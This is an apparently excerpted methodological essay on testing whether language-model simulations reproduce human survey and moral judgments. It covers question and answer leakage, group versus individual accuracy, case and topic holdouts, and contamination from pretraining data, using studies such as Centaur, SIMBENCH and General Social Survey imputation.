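To screen for such overlaps, the researchers paired every survey question with every interview question, making 54,694 pairs, and had the language model GPT-4.1 flag the pairs that asked for the same information. It flagged 24 survey questions, and the researchers confirmed each one by hand. They found two more by reviewing pairs for which the model's answer was uncertain. A human coder then checked 500 pairs, chosen to include those the model was most likely to have missed, and found one more question. Dropping these 27 questions lowered the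 accuracy of the interview simulations from 72.4% to 69.4%.

Comparing the wording of questions misses some leaks, because people volunteer information. Someone who mentions being on disability for 17 years has more or less answered whether they have a supervisor at work. The researcher therefore has to search the person's answers as well as the questions. Park and colleagues did this for 200 people, using a language model to label whether each transcript stated or implied the answer to each test question. Transcripts stated the answer outright for 32% of questions about facts and behavior, but for only 2% about political attitudes and 1% about social and moral attitudes. For both kinds of attitude question, about a quarter of answers were stated or implied. A validation of moral or political judgments is therefore less exposed to direct copying than the overall figure of one in ten suggests,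 but it is still exposed to inference.

Earlier survey answers can leak in the same way. The wording screen found no synonymous General Social Survey questions, but the later search found that about 5% of the answers being predicted were stated in the same person's other answers. Nearly all of these came from closely related questions, such as those about citizenship or a spouse. In other pairs, one answer is related to the other but doesn't state it. For example, when predicting someone's view of sex before marriage, the model had access to their answer to the follow-up about people in their early teens.

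Reusing public data with repeated waves can give a model the answers it is being tested on. The descriptions in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* use a person's fourth-wave answer whenever a question appeared twice. That was reasonable for testing on new studies, but a researcher who tested the same descriptions on the original 88 questions would be giving the model each person's retest answers.

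When the researcher finds an overlap, she can drop the question from the test or remove the overlapping material from the prompt. Dropping questions is simpler but changes what the test covers; most of the 27 that Park and colleagues dropped were about demographic facts. Removing material keeps the test intact. Removing the item and its near-copies is enough to support a claim about new cases on a known topic, but a claim about new topics requires removing everything on the topic, including relevant passages of the interview. Reporting the score before and after the removal shows readers how much the overlap contributed.

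### Community averages and individual members

A simulator can predict a community's average exactly and still be wrong about everyone in it. In the mole case from the invented table, for example, Ana and Chidi might be over 60 while Ben and Dana are under 30.

| | Ana | Chidi | Ben | Dana | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Simulated rating | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
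| Error | +1 | +3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

The simulated average matches the real one exactly, but the individual ratings are off by 2 points on average. The simulator also reverses the age difference. The real averages are 1.5 for the older pair and 3.5 for the younger pair, while the simulated averages are 3.5 for the older pair and 1.5 for the younger pair.

The error in a community's average is the average of the individual errors, so positive and negative ones cancel. Squared errors can't cancel, and for groups of any size they divide into three parts:

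mean squared individual error = (error in the overall average)² + variance of the groups' average errors + average variance of errors within groups

The two variances weight each group by its size. In the example, the three parts add up to 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. A test of the overall average measures only the first part, and a test of each group's average adds the second. Neither measures the third, so the group-level results from Suh and colleagues don't directly show whether a model can predict a particular person's answers. If a group splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, a simulator can predict that split perfectly and still predict group members' individual answers no better than chance.

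In Park and colleagues' study, 64% of participants cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Among the simulations built from survey answers, 68% cooperated. The simulations predicted the community's rate well but had almost no ability to identify who would cooperate. The correlation across people between simulated and real choices was only 0.06, compared with 0.31 between people's own choices two weeks apart.

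Good individual scores don't guarantee a good average either. If 70% of a community would answer "yes", predicting "yes" for everyone is right 70% of the time but puts the community's support at 100%. The fine-tuned model in the same study had the lowest individual error of any simulation in the economic games, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. In the trust game, it sent 90% of the money on average, while real participants sent 68%. Toubia and colleagues had a similar problem with a question about a risky vaccine. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their simulations did.

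A validation should therefore report the community average, the averages of the groups that matter for the decision, and individual accuracy if the claim is about individuals. The overall score can improve even if accuracy falls for some groups. In *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, Simmons and Savinov (2024) added survey data from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies to their prompts. Predictions improved overall, but the benefit varied a lot between demographic groups, and data that improved predictions for one group sometimes made them worse for another.

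Differences in accuracy between groups also need to be compared with differences in how consistently each group answers. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points with demographic descriptions and 5.2 points with interviews and survey answers. The gap in people's own retest consistency was also 5.2 points, so the remaining difference in accuracy may reflect how consistently people answer more than model error.

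## Holding out cases and whole topics

A participant split tests the simulator on new people but familiar cases. A claim about cases nobody has rated needs a case split, and a claim about a new subject needs a topic split. Deciding which cases and topics really differ takes much longer than assigning cases to the two sides of the split.

### Drawing a sample of cases

Hullman and colleagues point to an old argument in psychology that experimental materials, like participants, are a sample, because researchers usually want their results to hold for other materials of the same type. Cases are a sample too, so before collecting any judgments, the researcher should write down the population of cases her claim covers.

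If the simulator will judge real requests to an assistant, the population can be a month of logged requests. If the cases don't exist yet, the researcher can generate them from a template. For example, twelve kinds of request, five kinds of user and four things the assistant might do make 240 cases. She removes the combinations that make no sense, draws 60 of the rest at random and asks people to judge them.

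She should draw cases at random because people who pick them by hand tend to pick clear ones, which are easy to predict. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reused 30 one-sentence moral scenarios from earlier studies. Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, gave ratings that correlated at 0.99 with the average human ratings. But people had rated all 30 acts as clearly good or clearly bad. Going by the published averages, a predictor that gave one rating to every good act and another to every bad act would also reach 0.99.

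### Grouping near-copies before the split

Suppose the four people in the invented community also rated two new actions by an AI assistant, shown below with their ratings of the mole case.

| | Ana | Ben | Chidi | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a mole in a photo looks harmless | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Looks at a picture of a skin spot and says not to worry | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Says a lease in a photo looks safe to sign | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

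The skin-spot case rewords the mole case. If the mole case is in the building data and the skin-spot case is in the test, a simulator can copy each person's mole rating and be off by only 0.25 points on average. Without the mole case, the only medical rating it could copy is the one for the painkiller dose, and its average error would be 1 point. With the mole case included, the researcher would think she had tested a new case, when she had mostly tested whether people answer the same question the same way twice.

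Near-copies get into a study in many ways. Surveys repeat questions with small changes, language models asked for 100 cases write variations on 30, and some cases are the reverse of others ("should refuse" and "should answer"). Candidate replies to the same user prompt should also be grouped together when cases are held out.

Kim and Lee used a method that works well for finding such copies. They needed to match General Social Survey questions with 643,283 questions from other polls. They converted each question into a numerical vector representing its meaning and kept the pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (identical directions score 1). Then they had a language model judge whether the two questions in each pair asked the same thing or only shared a topic. A researcher looking for leaks should set the similarity threshold lower and read the borderline pairs herself, because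 a missed copy inflates the score, while a false match does little harm.

If case A matches B and B matches C, all three form one group, and the whole group goes into either the building data or the test. Near-copies belong together even if their answers differ somewhat. When the General Social Survey and another poll asked a matched question in the same year, their results differed by 11 percentage points on average, but the rank correlation was still 0.82, which is more than enough to help a simulator predict one result from the other.

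Similar wording can also hide a real difference in meaning. Schröder and colleagues changed "to shame him" to "to shave him" in a scenario about cutting off an elder's beard, and the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 to 4. In the main test, it's safest to keep such a pair on the same side of the split. In a separate test, the researcher can put the original in the building data and the altered version in the test. A simulator that copies the original's rating will then score worse, so the result shows whether the simulator responds to the change in meaning.

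### Deciding where a topic ends

If a researcher holds out legal advice as a new topic but leaves the medical cases in the building data, the lease case may still be easy to predict. People may judge the lease and the mole by the same principle, that an assistant shouldn't reassure someone about something a professional ought to check. Copying each person's mole rating predicts the lease ratings with an average error of 0.25. If the researcher also removes all the medical cases, the obvious lookup is each person's average on the two political cases, and the error rises to 1.25.

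Whether the lower figure is misleading depends on the claim. It's fair evidence about other subjects to which people apply the same principle, such as tax advice, but not about cases where people have to weigh things that never came up in the building data, such as an assistant reporting a user's crime to the police.

There is no formula for drawing the boundaries, but some habits help:

- Fix the topics before scoring any predictions, so that the scores can't influence them.
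- Ask people in a pilot why they gave their ratings, and put cases that attract the same reasons in the same topic.
- Check whether people's ratings correlate about as strongly across two topics as within each. If they do, merge the topics.
- When a case belongs to two topics, as the painkiller dose belongs to medicine and parenting, keep it out of the building data whenever either topic is under test.

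If two sensible boundaries remain, the researcher can run the test with both and report both scores. The test holds out each topic in turn. Five topics of 100 cases each provide only five tests of transfer to a new topic, so the error bars will be wide.

### Unseen statements about abortion

Fish and colleagues ran a case split as part of a larger project. Their process condenses many people's written opinions into a short slate of statements, and its aim is that no sizable group with a shared view goes unrepresented. To do this, it needs to know how each person would rate statements they have never seen. It gets these ratings from a preference-prediction query, which takes one participant's survey answers and a new statement and returns a predicted rating. (They call it a discriminative query.)

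Fish and colleagues recruited 100 US residents, who wrote at length about abortion and then rated how well each of five example statements captured their viewpoint, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). Participants also explained each rating. To predict a person's rating of one statement, the researchers gave GPT-4o that person's written answers, along with their ratings and explanations for the other four statements. The model assigns a probability to each rating from 0 to 6, and the prediction is the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities.

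Fish and colleagues held out each of the five statements in turn for all 100 people, which gave 500 predictions. The mean absolute error was 0.93 on the seven-point scale. They also compared pairs of predictions whose real ratings differed. The query ordered 86.7% of these pairs correctly, while a constant prediction would get 50%. Knowing which statements are popular could explain some of that accuracy, but it can't help when both ratings are of the same statement, and the query still ordered 83.3% of those pairs correctly. For two ratings by the same person, where knowing who rates generously doesn't help, the figure was 87.4%.

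This is good evidence that the query can predict these people's ratings of another statement about abortion. Abortion is probably one of the easier topics for it, because people who have written several paragraphs on the subject have usually made clear which side they are on, and that largely determines how they will rate a statement.

The process also used the query on statements unlike the five in the test. A language model wrote new statements for particular groups of participants, and the process chose those with the highest predicted ratings. This favors statements whose ratings the query overestimates. The original 100 people never rated the new statements, so the predictions cannot be checked against human ratings.

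A fresh sample of 100 people rated the final slate of five statements, along with a simpler slate of five that GPT-4o had written directly from everyone's answers. Fish and colleagues then matched 20 people to each statement on the slate so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for the simpler slate. This tests the slate but not the query's predictions, because the new participants had written nothing from which the query could predict their ratings. Using their actual ratings to match them to statements also pushes the result up. The average rating was 2.74 across all ten statements, but 5.31 for matched statements on the final slate.

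Every statement in both surveys concerned abortion, so neither tests transfer to another topic. A further study could test two claims. The first is that the method works on other topics when people have written about them. To test this, the researcher would fix the prompt, collect writing and ratings on several new topics, and score each one. The second, much more ambitious claim is that people's writing about abortion is enough to predict their ratings on another topic, such as AI medical advice. Testing this requires removing from the prompt everything participants wrote or rated on the tested topic.

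### Questions the General Social Survey never asked

Kim and Lee's study shows how much the score can fall when the simulator has no answers to the tested question. They removed data from the General Social Survey in three different ways. For each, they removed about a tenth of the data, fitted their model to the rest, and repeated this with a different tenth until they had tested everything. In the table, AUC measures individual predictions, and the other two columns compare the predicted share of people giving the positive answer with the real share.

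| What they removed | AUC | Correlation of shares | Shares predicted within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered single answers | 0.868 | above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in a given year | 0.862 | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

Holding out scattered answers barely tests the language model. Matrix factorization reached 0.856 using only patterns in the table of answers, without the text of the questions.

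Predicting missing question-years is easier than it sounds, because the model still had answers to the same question from other years, and opinion on most questions moves slowly. When Kim and Lee shuffled the part of the model that represents the year, the AUC in this test fell only from 0.857 to 0.849. Shuffling the part that represents the question lowered it to 0.509, about the level of guessing.

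Kim and Lee worried that closely related questions were revealing the answers. The survey groups its questions into modules, such as a set about the environment, and designers tend to add or drop a whole module at once. In one check, Kim and Lee therefore removed modules instead of single questions. The correlation fell to 0.937, but the share of predictions within 5 points hardly changed, at 72.8%. In another, they removed the questions whose answers correlated most with the target. For the question on same-sex marriage, these included two other questions about homosexuality, with correlations of 0.645 and 0.628. Even removing the 50 most correlated questions lowered the AUC only slightly.

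These checks are reassuring about filling in missing years, but not about predicting answers to unasked questions. Kim and Lee ran them on the missing-years task, where the model could still learn about a question from its other years. In the unasked-question test, they removed questions at random, so other questions from the same module would usually have stayed in the data used to build the model. The 0.701 score therefore comes from a case split. A topic split would remove the entire module from every year, and the score would probably be lower.

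The choice of language model matters much more for unasked questions than for the other tasks. The AUC was 0.573 with RoBERTa-large, 0.661 with GPT-J-6B and 0.701 with Alpaca-7B. All three are small and old, so a newer model may well do better. Kim and Lee also tried prompting GPT-4o with each person's answers to the ten questions most correlated with the target. It was 70.3% accurate, compared with 67.2% for their own model. But nobody can know which questions correlate with one that has never been asked. Kim and Lee needed the held-out answers to choose the ten, so the comparison isn't a clean case split.

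### Related questions in a Taiwanese survey

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* held out cases rather than whole topics, although it presents the held-out questions as attitudes on topics the models have never seen. It used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's elections in January 2024. Three open-weight models received a person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and had to predict the same person's answers to 14 others. By design, each of those 14 had at least one "anchor" in the prompt, a question about a related part of the same subject. For example, to predict how much someone trusted political parties, a model could use that person's trust in other institutions.

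The prompt also included the population's overall distribution of answers. This reveals the community's judgment, so the test can only measure how well a model tells individuals apart.

The best model predicted 52.1% of answers exactly. Always choosing the most common answer would get 46.6%. A random forest (a standard statistical method) fitted to about 960 other respondents' answers to the target questions got 58.3%.

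Accuracy varied widely by topic. The three models together averaged 67.2% on which party would do most to improve welfare and 23.3% on sovereignty, where people placed themselves between independence and unification with China. The answer scales explain part of this gap, since the three lowest-scoring topics were the only ones with eleven possible answers, which makes an exact match harder. But the random forest got 56.1% on sovereignty, so the scale can't be the whole explanation. The paper suggests that safety training made the models hedge on a sensitive topic. The evidence is mixed, since removing the safety training raised one model's score on the question from 12.0% to 18.5% and lowered another's from 28.2% to 18.6%. Someone planning to simulate opinion on sovereignty would have learned little from the overall 52%, so a validation should report each topic separately.

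### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tested their model on material further from its training data. They built the model, Centaur, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments transcribed as text. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives two options equal odds scores 0.69.

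| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Known task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the underlying choices the same, so it comes close to a reworded case. The third row adds a third option to a task in which people choose repeatedly between two sources of reward. The training data included experiments with more than three options but none with exactly three. Logical reasoning comes closest to a new topic. Binz and colleagues deliberately kept it out of the training data, though they included problems on probabilistic and causal reasoning.

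Fine-tuning helped in every row, but scores can't be compared between rows because the tasks have different numbers of options. The reasoning items, on which Centaur scored 1.65, came from the Law School Admission Test. Its questions normally have five answers, and guessing evenly among five scores 1.61. If all the responses were to five-answer questions, Centaur improved on a poor starting point but still did slightly worse than guessing.

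Schröder and colleagues tested Centaur on moral scenarios with small changes that reversed or removed the point, like the one about the beard. Its correlation with average human ratings dropped from 0.99 on the originals to 0.61 on the altered versions. Llama without the fine-tuning did about as well, at 0.64. The altered scenarios are often strange (one has someone closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito), and human ratings of them were less spread out, which by itself tends to lower a correlation. But Centaur's ratings also changed too little, moving by 1.25 points on average while people's moved by 2.20. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, or are built on one that does, so newer models need to be tested separately.

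Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting someone's next choice from their real previous choices is too easy a test. A rule that repeats the person's last choice does fairly well, since people often stay with one option for many rounds. If the same rule has to produce a whole sequence, it tends to stay with its first option indefinitely. When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sequences in a task where the better option changes halfway through, some runs never switched. On a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training, a specialized model beat it at both prediction and generation. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored the options in one of its training tasks much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that it missed the effect the task was designed to measure.

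Simulated surveys can have the same problem. A simulator might predict a resident's twenty-first answer well from their first twenty real answers. But if it has to complete the questionnaire for someone who has answered nothing, it bases later answers on its own earlier ones, including its mistakes.

Other critics doubt that Centaur's new domains were new, or that it understood the tasks. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur had a single task in all 160 experiments: finishing a story about someone taking part in an experiment. That may fairly describe what the model does, but it doesn't settle how far its predictions generalize, and the paper accepts that such models may become increasingly accurate. The validity of a topic split depends on how much the data used to build the model reveal about the answers on the tested topic, and a shared text format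 reveals very little.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, see a fundamental limitation in how Centaur understands instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they think it learned statistical shortcuts from its training data and doesn't respond to what the questions mean. If they are right, the result for new participants is the least informative of the four because the same shortcuts would work for anyone in the same experiment. The shortcuts might also work when only the story changes. It's harder to see how they would produce the gain in logical reasoning.

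### Sampling from a defined set of cases

With all of these tests, the user has to guess how similar her own cases are to the tested ones. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, avoid this by listing every case the claim covers and testing a random sample of them.

They began with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each gets that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Using data from fewer than 200 people, they found a mixture of prompts, each describing a different level of strategic reasoning, that made GPT-4o's choices resemble the human ones. For comparison, they fitted a mixture of prompts that each told the model to always pick a particular number. That mixture matched the human choices perfectly, but on two variants of the game it did worse than GPT-4o with no instructions, while the strategic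 prompts did better. Holding out some players of the original game couldn't have exposed the problem, because they would have made much the same choices as the others.

Manning and Horton then defined a large family of games by varying the lowest and highest numbers, the size of the bonus, the rule for winning it and a few other features. Some bonus rules ignore one of the settings, so many combinations were the same game. Merging the duplicates left 883,320 games. They drew 1,500 of these, recorded the simulated choices, and only then recruited 4,500 people, each of whom played one game. After exclusions, they had 4,249 people and 1,490 games, or about three people per game.

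To compare two predictors, A and B, they calculated A's advantage in each game:

advantage in a game = average over its players of [log p_A(choice) − log p_B(choice)]

Here p_A(choice) is the probability that A gave to what the player actually chose. The average advantage over the sampled games is an unbiased estimate of the average over all the games, weighted by how likely each was to be drawn. The variance of the estimate is approximately

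(variance of the true advantage between games + average of [variance within a game ÷ players in that game]) ÷ number of games

Adding players per game reduces only the part in square brackets, while adding games reduces the whole expression. So three players per game were enough, and a researcher with a fixed budget should usually add more cases before adding more ratings per case.

The strategic prompts gave the human choices 1.54 times as much probability, on average, as GPT-4o without instructions. The ratio was 1.48 against a standard behavioral model and 1.38 against game-theoretic equilibrium. These are geometric averages, and every predictor except the behavioral model included a 20% chance of a random choice so that no human choice had a probability of zero. The confidence intervals apply to the whole family of games, including the roughly 880,000 that nobody played.

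This works even if the model has memorized some of the games, which is why Hullman and colleagues describe it as a way around the no-leakage condition. Suppose a set has 1,000 cases, and the model has memorized human answers to 100 of them. Its error is 0.2 on those and 1.0 on the rest, so its average error is 0.92. A random sample of 200 cases will include about 20 memorized ones, and the model's expected error on the sample is also 0.92. If the researcher instead tested 200 well-known cases, half of them memorized, she would find an error of 0.6. Memorization doesn't bias the estimate from the random sample because memorized cases appear in it about as often as they do in the full set.

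The guarantee covers only the set from which the cases were drawn. If next year's cases come from somewhere else and the model has memorized none of them, its error on them could be 1.0 or worse. The guarantee also requires that the model stay the same after the draw. If its developer later trains it on the published answers to the 200 sampled cases, those cases no longer represent the other 800.

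The draw has to follow the intended probabilities, and duplicates make this easy to get wrong. Manning and Horton meant to give every distinct game the same chance, but they mishandled the duplicates. The seven bonus rules that ignore one of the settings account for about 30% of the distinct games but got about 60% of the draws. Strictly speaking, the study's estimate is for that uneven mix. They found that the results depended little on the bonus rule, so the mistake probably made little difference. When accuracy varies with the kind of case, the researcher can correct for a known imbalance by giving the overrepresented cases less weight.

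For judgments of AI behavior, the 240 cases from the template could serve as the set. A random sample of them supports a claim about all 240, but not about kinds of request the template leaves out. To support a claim about new topics, the researcher would list the topics that might come up, draw some at random, and keep every case on those topics out of the data used to build the simulation.

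## How pretraining data inflates agreement

Even if a researcher holds out every case on a topic, the model may have seen the answers in pretraining, because her split affects only her own copy of the judgments.

This matters most for the hardest splits, where a good score looks most impressive. In the invented example with shares of variance, a lookup explained nothing for new participants on new topics. A model that had memorized the published average for each case would explain 0.40 of the variance there (the topic and case shares together), even if it could not predict reactions to a new case.

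### What can leak

If people had written online about the invented four-person survey, several kinds of text could have reached the model.

| Material in the training data | Example for the mole case | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the case | The question, in an appendix | Very little by itself |
| Published totals | A press release giving the average rating as 2.5 | Predictions of the community's average |
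| Individual records | A spreadsheet containing Dana's 3 | Predictions for Dana and people like her |
| Reports of what people think | An article noting that older users object more | Predictions of group differences |
| Policy debate | A column arguing that assistants should never interpret photos of skin | Guesses about which reasons will persuade people |

Leaked wording is the easiest kind of leak to detect, but it gives a model the least information about the answers. Ludwig and colleagues sampled 10,000 bills from the US Congress and gave GPT-4o the first half of each description. The model completed 344 of them word for word. It also predicted whether bills would pass the House with 91.2% accuracy, which they attributed to its training on the text. But only 7.4% of the bills passed, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been 92.6% accurate. The completions are strong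 evidence that GPT-4o trained on the descriptions, but the accuracy figure isn't evidence that this training helped it predict votes.

Published totals inflate agreement most when the claim is about a community's average, because the totals already give that average. They help much less in predicting individuals' answers. A model that knows only the national totals can do no better than give everyone the most common answer, which was far less accurate than the best prompted simulation in the study by Park and colleagues. A baseline built from the totals therefore shows how much of a score a leak of totals could explain. Models can fail to beat that baseline. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, had three leading models answer for demographic groups in ten American and Canadian surveys, and their answers were less accurate than a baseline that gave every group the survey's average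 answer.

A file of individual records could contain Dana's own rating, but the model is more likely to learn from it which answers go together, for example that people who accept the mole case tend to accept the lease case too. Researchers can also leak records by sending them to a commercial model. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that users may have passed 263 benchmarks (standard test sets) to OpenAI this way.

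Reports and debates are the hardest material to trace, because they needn't share any wording with the test case. They can also reveal later events. In one test that Ludwig and colleagues cite, Llama 2 had to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held in late 2019, and it mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o still completed 330 of the bill descriptions exactly when given that instruction.

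### When the simulator repeats its developer's rules

Cases about AI behavior have two further sources of leakage: the rules developers publish for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and the data some developers release from public consultations, such as CoVal. Both can enter pretraining as ordinary web text. They may also shape the model in later training, when the developer rewards replies that follow its rules. A model asked what a community would accept may then give the answer its developer trained it to give.

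Suppose a company's rules match the majority view of the public on 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases. A simulator that only applies the rules gets 80% agreement. It is wrong on all 20 cases where the public disagrees with the company, and those cases are the main reason to consult the public. Researchers can catch this by scoring those 20 cases separately and by using the answers the rules imply as a baseline.

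There is some evidence, though not about AI norms specifically, that later training distorts simulations. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers into a benchmark on which a uniform guess scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100. They compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but lowered them where people are most divided. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about Machiavellianism or belief in conspiracy theories. Hu and colleagues think this is because such answers conflict with what developers train models to express.

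### How much exposure adds

A test case is exposed if the training data reveals its answer. Suppose 30% of the test cases are exposed, and the simulator agrees with people on 95% of those and 65% of the rest.

reported agreement = 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 65% = 28.5% + 45.5% = 74%

On new cases, the researcher should expect 65%, so the reported figure is 9 points too high. In general:

overstatement = share of cases exposed × (agreement on exposed cases − agreement on the rest)

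Exposure can also reverse a comparison between models. A second model that trained on none of the test cases might score 70% across them. It would look worse than the first model (70% against 74%), although it is better on new cases (70% against 65%).

Memorization may not account for all 9 points. Pollsters and journalists tend to pick questions that divide the parties, and those may be easier to predict even without exposure. If agreement on the exposed cases would have been 75% without exposure, agreement on the whole test would have been 68%. Exposure would then account for 6 of the 9 points and the easier cases for the other 3. For new cases that resemble the unexposed ones, 65% is still the right forecast.

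### The "no training leakage" condition

Ludwig and colleagues state formally when a test score carries over to the population of cases it is supposed to represent. For each case r in that population:

- D_r is 1 if the researcher's test includes the case, and 0 otherwise.
- t_r is 1 if the model's training data includes the case, and 0 otherwise.
- q_r(t_r) is the probability that the case has this training status, given what the researcher knows about the training data.
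- q_r(t_r | D_r = 1) is the same probability once she also knows that the case is in the test.
- ℓ_r is the model's error on the case.

There is no training leakage when

E[ Σ D_r × ( q_r(t_r | D_r = 1) / q_r(t_r) − 1 ) × ℓ_r ] = 0

where the sum runs over all the cases and E is the average over the samples the researcher might have drawn.

The ratio comes from Bayes' rule. The training data is fixed by the time of the test. Given that data, a case's chance of being in the test is its ordinary chance multiplied by the ratio. The test gives the case too much weight if the ratio is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. The condition requires these distortions to cancel out.

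Knowing that a case is in the test should not help predict whether the model trained on it, or at least not in a way related to how well the model does on it. Ludwig and colleagues compare a violation of this condition to omitted-variable bias, with training status as the omitted variable.

Suppose the claim covers a large set of cases, 10% of which are in the training data. The researcher prefers well-known cases, so 30% of her test cases are in the training data. The ratio is 3 for exposed cases (0.30 ÷ 0.10) and about 0.78 for the others (0.70 ÷ 0.90). With the agreement rates used above, her test shows 74% agreement, compared with 68% for the whole set (0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 65%), so the leakage term is 6 points.

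If the model did equally well on exposed and unexposed cases, the term would be zero despite the overlap. The formula is therefore less strict than the paper's plain-language version, which rules out any overlap. But it assumes that each case enters the test and the training data independently of the others. This rarely holds exactly for surveys, because their questions usually go online together.

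### When the condition holds, and when nobody needs it

A researcher usually can't calculate the ratio, so she has to make the condition hold by design. She can test on judgments that have stayed confidential, or on judgments collected after the developer published the model's parameters. She can also draw cases at random from a complete list, as Manning and Horton did with their games. The draw can't depend on what the model trained on, so the ratio is 1 for every case.

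When a survey table has real blanks, a random-cell split draws only from answers that people gave, and some of those may be online. Nobody answered the blank cells, so there are no answers to publish. The tested cells are therefore more likely to be in the simulator's pretraining data than the cells it will fill, even if the researcher chose them at random.

The condition isn't needed when the claim covers only the data in hand. Someone who has every judgment from a finished consultation may just want to know how closely a model reproduces them. Memorized answers can count toward that agreement, provided she claims nothing about other cases.

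Contamination also matters less if simulated judgments only supplement real ones. The researcher can collect human judgments on a random sample of cases, measure the simulator's average error on it, and subtract that error from the simulated average for all cases. This corrects for error from any source, including uneven memorization. In trials on congressional bills, Ludwig and colleagues found that a similar correction worked well with as few as 125 human-labeled bills out of 5,000.

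### Sources that models have probably trained on

The Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole is very poor test material. People describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong, readers post verdicts and vote on them, and the forum labels the post with the top-voted verdict. A single public page therefore contains the case, the individual judgments, the community's judgment and the reasons for it. The forum is attractive because it has a huge supply of everyday moral cases with verdicts attached, but a model may agree with those verdicts only because it trained on them.

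Survey results are almost as accessible. Pew Research Center's web reports include totals, often broken down by party, and the General Social Survey publishes results by question and year. Anyone who tests a model on an old question from either should assume that the totals are in its training data. Individual answers are harder to access because they are usually in data files that require statistical software.

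Hu and colleagues rely on that difference to defend their benchmark. They argue that nearly all of their source data come as files in specialized formats, such as those for R or SAS, which standard web-scraping tools can't read as text. This is a good argument about individual records, but the benchmark asks models to predict totals, and survey organizations and newspapers print totals as ordinary text. The argument also gets weaker with time, because they have posted the benchmark, with its totals, on GitHub and Hugging Face.

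Hu and colleagues also point out that a model that had seen thousands of individual answers would still have to add them up for a group such as women in Slovakia. That's persuasive for obscure groups, but about half of the benchmark concerns each dataset's participants as a whole, and their totals are more likely to have been published. The best models scored only about 60 out of 100 on American survey questions, which rules out perfect recall, but leaked answers could still have raised that score from, say, 50. Scores also rose steadily with model size, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of real ability. But larger models also memorize more, so memorization could produce the same pattern. Hu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out contamination.

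The best-known early result in this field comes from Dillion and colleagues (2023), who reported in *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 published moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings. That model is now obsolete, and the result is mostly of historical interest. The scenarios came from earlier studies, so the training data may have included them, their average ratings, or papers discussing both. Ludwig and colleagues make the same objection to simulated experiments in general, and argue that the real test is how a model behaves in entirely new designs. The high correlation could also have arisen without contamination, because a correlation near 1 is easy to reach when every act is plainly good or plainly bad, as the 30 scenarios reused by Schröder and colleagues showed.

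Later tests only partly support the objection. Memorized ratings would explain why Centaur did so much worse on the altered scenarios from Schröder and colleagues, but so would insensitivity to small changes in wording. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 published studies in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, so they can't have simply reproduced the published findings. Publicity doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either, since models predicted some datasets in *SIMBENCH* less well than ordinary opinion questions, including the Moral Machine, a heavily publicized experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare.

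### Do simulators do better on much-polled questions?

If leaked answers inflate agreement, simulators should do best on the questions that pollsters ask often. Verasight published some evidence of this in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, June 2026). The company sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulations doing badly. Morris, Leff and Enns built 1,000 simulated Americans from census records and used data from about 15,000 Verasight respondents to give each one a likely party, ideology and 2024 vote. They then had GPT-5.4 estimate the answers to 16 questions.

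The average error was 1.8 points for voting intention in the congressional elections and 2.1 points for approval of President Trump. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on a question about the US strike in Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after the model was trained. Morris and colleagues note that the model could learn from thousands of published polls about Trump.

Their own figures suggest another explanation. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variance in answers to the two best-predicted questions, and each simulated person was assigned all three. A model that had never trained on a poll could do well on both questions by assuming that Republicans mostly support a Republican president. The Venezuela question is also a poor comparison because it asked how much people had heard about the strike, not whether they approved of it.

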